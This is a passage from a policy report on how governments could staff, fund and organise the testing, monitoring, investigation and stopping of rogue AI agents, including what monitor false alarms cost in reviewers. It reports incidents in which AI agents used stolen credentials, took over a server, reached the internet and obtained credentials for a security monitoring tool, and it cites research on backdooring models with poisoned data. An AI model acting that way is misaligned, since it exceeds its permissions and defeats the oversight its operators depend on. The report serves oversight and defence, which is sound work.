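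A donor-funded body with no legal powers would have trouble getting closed data. Many of the most revealing traces belong to companies, and the safety institutes the body would use as intermediaries often lack them too. It could publish a warning, but it could not demand a log or stop a run. Governments might also hesitate to send it material that exposes a flaw in their own systems.

It would still fill a gap as a place to compare reports from many countries, because a hospital in one country and a ministry in another could each have one unusual log entry and neither would think to ask the other.

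### Matching tasks to bodies

No single arrangement covers all six tasks. The table gives the division that the evidence from 2026 best supports.

| Task | Body best placed | What it would still need | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | A government tester, alongside the developer | A right to access, including training information | Fair for misuse; thin for rogue behaviour |
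| Watching internal runs | The developer, with embedded evaluators checking its searches | Access that the company cannot withdraw, and freedom to report on unreleased models | Thin: the fullest placement began only in October 2026 |
| Watching customers' use | The company hosting the model, together with the customer | Auditors who check monitoring and logs without reading everyone's conversations | Thin: even METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data |
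| Detection on the internet | National cyber agencies, with an international body comparing reports | Shared formats, and a lawful route to closed data | Thin: nobody has tested the international proposal |
| Investigation | An independent team that a civilian authority appoints | A legal right to complete logs and private interviews, and more than six days | Fair, but it rests largely on one outside investigation |
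| Ordering a stop | The operator first, then a regulator or minister separate from the tester | A statute that covers internal runs as well as products on sale | Very thin: the EU's powers are new and may not reach internal runs |

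## The staff, machines and money a government would need

Several of the public bodies that could take on this work would need more staff, their own computing power and enough time with each model before its release. Britain has begun to fund this on a serious scale. The United States, home to most frontier developers, spends far less on its civilian testers.

### What the existing bodies have

UK AISI publishes the clearest figures, listing £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and over £15 million for grants to outside researchers. It also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, though that is the value of machines it shares with other researchers. The UK government commits to guaranteeing the institute dedicated computing access in its Compute Roadmap.

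CAISSI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Star reported the same figure in May, so CAISSI seems to have taken on voluntary incident reports without a larger budget. Britain's October AI plans included £10 million a year just to study AI's effects on jobs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

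The same British budget added £120 million for UK AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over four years, that would raise the institute's annual funding by almost half. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists two other items relevant to rogue agents: £70 million for the National Cyber Security Centre to fund a centre that will track weaknesses in the country's systems, and £40 million to establish a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents".

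The new unit matters because the existing public bodies all added work on rogue AI to their other duties. Its size will depend on how many years the money has to last. If £40 million covered four years and each employee cost £200,000 a year in pay and overheads, the unit could employ about 50 people, with nothing left for computing.

American cyber agencies are harder to assess. The NSA's budget is classified, so outsiders cannot compare its Super Intelligence Security Center with the civilian bodies. CISA has reportedly lost about a third of its workforce since early 2025, while preparing for a reporting law that could cover hundreds of thousands of organisations. On 4 October President Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". How much the force helps detection will depend on whether it gets its own technical staff or only coordinates other agencies' staff.

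The EU AI Office employs lawyers and policy specialists as well as technical staff, so its total headcount would be a poor guide to how many people could read an agent's records in the week of an incident.

Security clearances narrow the choice of staff further. NSA employees need top secret clearance, which suits them to cases where the intruder might be a foreign state. UK AISI mixes former intelligence officers with researchers from universities and AI companies, and an American leads its red team. The United States generally grants clearances only to its own citizens, so an American agency would struggle to hire a foreigner to lead a similar team on classified work. A unit could partly avoid this problem by letting uncleared specialists read AI agents' records and keeping a smaller cleared team for questions about foreign intruders.

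### An American study of readiness

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 Center for a New American Security study, Egan, Michaels and Withers set out what the US government would need to catch up. They argue that private companies hold most of the technical expertise but lack the national security knowledge and commercial incentive to manage risks to the country. They expect voluntary information sharing to become less adequate as companies have more to lose by being open. By their figures, private owners also hold almost 94% of the AI computing power in the United States, so the government has few machines of its own.

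They want the government to build three capacities:

- Situational awareness means detecting and analysing new AI risks, and telling the people who need to know.
- Policy agility means being able to change rules quickly and in proportion as a threat develops.
- Incident response means containing the damage when something goes wrong.

Each capacity supports the others. Learning from an incident helps a government know what to look for, and seeing a risk early gives it time to prepare a response. The study makes nine main recommendations and devotes an appendix to funding CAISI (since renamed CAISSI). The table compares some of the recommendations with what had happened by early December 2026.

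| Recommendation | Progress |
|---|---|
| Make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks | Partial: it helped to write the October practices, but operators report to both it and the NSA |
| Fund CAISI well enough to do that job | Little sign of it: about $10 million a year |
| Plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail | Members of Congress have proposed compulsory reporting, but reports to CAISSI remain voluntary |
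| Involve AI companies and experts in updating CISA's incident playbooks | Related progress: CISA co-published the October practices, and a task group of NIST's AI consortium commented on them |
| Hold regular exercises with companies and non-profits | NIST plans to help organise them |
| Set up a way to review incidents and learn from them | Partial: CAISSI and the NSA collect voluntary reports |
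| Harmonise policy with allies | Mixed: Britain and the United States cooperate on testing, but have had trouble over access to new models |

Egan and colleagues also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers, contingency plans for particular AI risks, regular reports to Congress, and a working group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. The Super Intelligence Force might take over some of that group's coordination.

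Most of the progress so far has been guidance and consultation, which are fairly cheap. But when a document invites operators to send in reports, someone has to read them, and the recommendation on funding has advanced the least.

### What intelligence agencies could test

Some of the work needs knowledge that companies cannot buy. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose exercises in which teams from the US intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms try to poison frontier models with malicious training data. They worry that a foreign state or an insider might secretly alter a model. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of various sizes.

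Such tampering falls outside the October definition of a control incident, but many of the defences are the same. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among those who might tamper with a model, and they recommend tamper-proof logs and real-time monitoring.

According to the proposal, market incentives alone are unlikely to produce enough investment in these defences. An AI company can hire skilled hackers, but it cannot give them classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services work. An intelligence agency can attack the company as a capable state would, then tell the company's cleared staff what it did. The proposal sensibly leaves the poisoning to private firms, whose staff know more about training models.

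The same exercises could measure detection delay. By agreement, an agency's team could use a stolen password to move through a developer's research network as OpenAI's agents did, and record how long the developer took to see the intrusion and how long it took to connect the alerts and call someone who could stop it. In June, OpenAI took one day from the takeover of its server to do the first and nine days from the takeover to do the second.

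The main drawback is that an agency with an offensive mission would learn the weaknesses of companies whose products it buys and whose foreign customers it might want to spy on. A civilian body should therefore receive the full results and track the repairs.

Banerjee and Aarne also want federal research agencies such as DARPA to recruit three programme managers to work on detecting altered models, securing AI infrastructure, and controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. The request is modest, but it depends on finding three qualified people who will accept government pay.

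### An illustration of how many reviewers a desk would need

The monitoring example earlier gives a rough way to size a review desk. There, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raised 1,410 false alerts across about 141,000 harmless runs. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each, the work comes to:

1,410 × 0.5 = 705 hours, or 88 eight-hour days

This staffing estimate is illustrative, and the half hour is an assumption. The estimate also assumes that 141,000 runs arrive every 30 days and that each employee works 220 eight-hour days a year, or 1,760 hours. Staffing one position around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five employees.

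| False-alarm rate | False alerts per 30 days | Hours of review | Eight-hour days | Staff for the reviewing alone | Staff for round-the-clock cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,050 | 3,525 | 441 | 24 | 25 |
| 1% | 1,410 | 705 | 88 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 141 | 70.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.004% | About 6 | 3 | Less than 1 | Less than 0.1 | 5 |

Reducing a monitor's false-alarm rate saves a lot of staff until the rate falls to about 1%. Below that, the desk still needs five people, because an alert can arrive at any hour. A government tester is likely to be at this minimum. At a 1% rate, UK AISI's July tests would have produced only about one false alert, but someone would still have had to be on duty to stop a run.

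Five people would be too few at the 1% rate, although five looks like enough in the table. The reviewer on duty would be busy for 23.5 hours out of every 24. If alerts arrived at random, the average alert would wait nearly 12 hours for review. Adding a second reviewer to every shift would cut the average wait to a few minutes but would require five more employees. For a desk meant to stop agents while they are running, the second reviewer is probably worth more than a small improvement in the monitor.

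Real incidents take far longer than half an hour to investigate. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack took three people six days on site, or 18 working days in total, not counting the time they spent writing. The six affected runs that Anthropic found in July came from three incidents. Three investigations of that length would take 54 working days, compared with 88 for all the false alerts.

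Britain can afford ten reviewers. UK AISI can pay staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, so ten people at the top rate would cost £1.45 million in salaries, about 2% of its annual funding. The same salaries, about $1.95 million, would take nearly a fifth of CAISI's budget.

AI assistants could do some of the reading, but deep analysis is expensive. The Hugging Face investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $300 per record. At that price, examining all 1,410 false alerts equally closely would cost more than $430,000. Many of the records in that investigation were exceptionally long, however, and a quick first check would be much cheaper. A government would need its own computing budget and models from more than one developer, so that it would not have to rely on help from a developer it was investigating.

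### Pay and recruitment

UK AISI's top pay is high for the public sector but low for this field. The Star reports that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty". Even so, AISI has grown from just over 30 technical researchers after nearly a year of operation to more than three times as many now. But people on a tour of duty eventually leave, so the institute has to keep recruiting to stay the same size. The National Agentic Security Unit should also expect to be well short of full staffing for its first year or two.

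Incident responders, network specialists, lawyers and duty officers can do much of the work in such a unit, and AI companies do not offer them as much as they offer machine-learning researchers. Some of the people who have left CISA would be well qualified.

The same specialists are in demand elsewhere, though, and emergencies tend to require them all at once. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A month later a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took some services offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. A unit staffed for an average week would have had few people to spare for a rogue agent during either incident.

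UK AISI also has new duties. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces that Burnham will open the institute's expertise to other countries, and that it will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Repairs after its July tests had already occupied several AISI teams. When the same people do testing and incident response, one serious incident can stop both.

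### Time with a model before release

Staff and machines are of little use if testers get the model too late. In September 2026 UK AISI had trouble getting new models to test. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not be able to test the two companies' new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them.

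Access had at least partly recovered by October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He added that with someone else's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The time a tester needs depends on how rare the behaviour is. In UK AISI's July tests, about one run in 12 contained an unsanctioned action. If separate runs behave independently, a tester would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such action, and could complete them in a few days. Anthropic's July review found a rate of about one run in 23,500, which would require roughly 70,000 runs for the same chance. More machines could complete those quickly, but people would still have to read the alerts.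 A 1% false-alarm rate would produce 700 false alerts, enough to occupy ten reviewers for more than four days.

Extra machines cannot speed up behaviour that takes a long time to develop. OpenAI's agents took two weeks to go from leaving notes on a shared server to reaching the internet. A quick test before release can give early warning of common failures, as UK AISI's six-day assessment of Mythos did for cyberattacks, but passing such a test is weak evidence that an agent will behave well in its third week on a task. Governments should therefore ask for access during training and keep testing after release, instead of relying only on a longer testing period just before release.

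### Building the capacity or buying it

A government could reasonably hire outside evaluators instead of recruiting its own staff. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research already employ some of the few people who can do this work, and they are not bound by civil service pay. A contract can start within weeks, while a new agency takes years to recruit. Demand is also uneven, so a government that bought help only during emergencies would not pay for idle experts the rest of the time. Smaller countries could share an evaluator that none of them could afford alone.

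These evaluators depend on the companies a government would want them to investigate. Even METR, which takes no fees for its risk assessments, relies on developers for access. If an agent at Anthropic caused an incident that METR's team there had missed, a government that hired METR to investigate would be asking it to examine its own work. Only a few other groups could investigate instead, and several of them work for OpenAI.

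Evaluators examine only what they are asked to. Ravindran and Joshi write in The New Indian Express that no independent party has investigated the later July attack on OpenAI's own systems, in which agents obtained credentials for a security monitoring tool. They want India to set up an independent body with the staff and equipment to assess AI systems and the environments that contain them.

Government staff can still have conflicts of interest. Many of UK AISI's leaders came from AI companies, and junior staff may hope to join one. But a government can set conditions for its employees that a contractor might refuse. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, when the company was worth a small fraction of what it is now. A public institute also still depends on developers, as the trouble over new models in September showed, but ministers can take the matter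 up with another government.

A mix of government staff and contractors seems best, with the government keeping the jobs that require independence. Its own staff should receive incident reports, hold the evidence, decide whether an event is an emergency, and know enough to tell when a contractor is wrong. Contractors could build simulated networks, study the internal workings of models, and supply extra investigators in a crisis. They should disclose recent work for developers, and none should lead an investigation of a client. The government should sign standing contracts with at least two contractors and arrange any security clearances before an incident begins, since it would have no time to do so afterwards.
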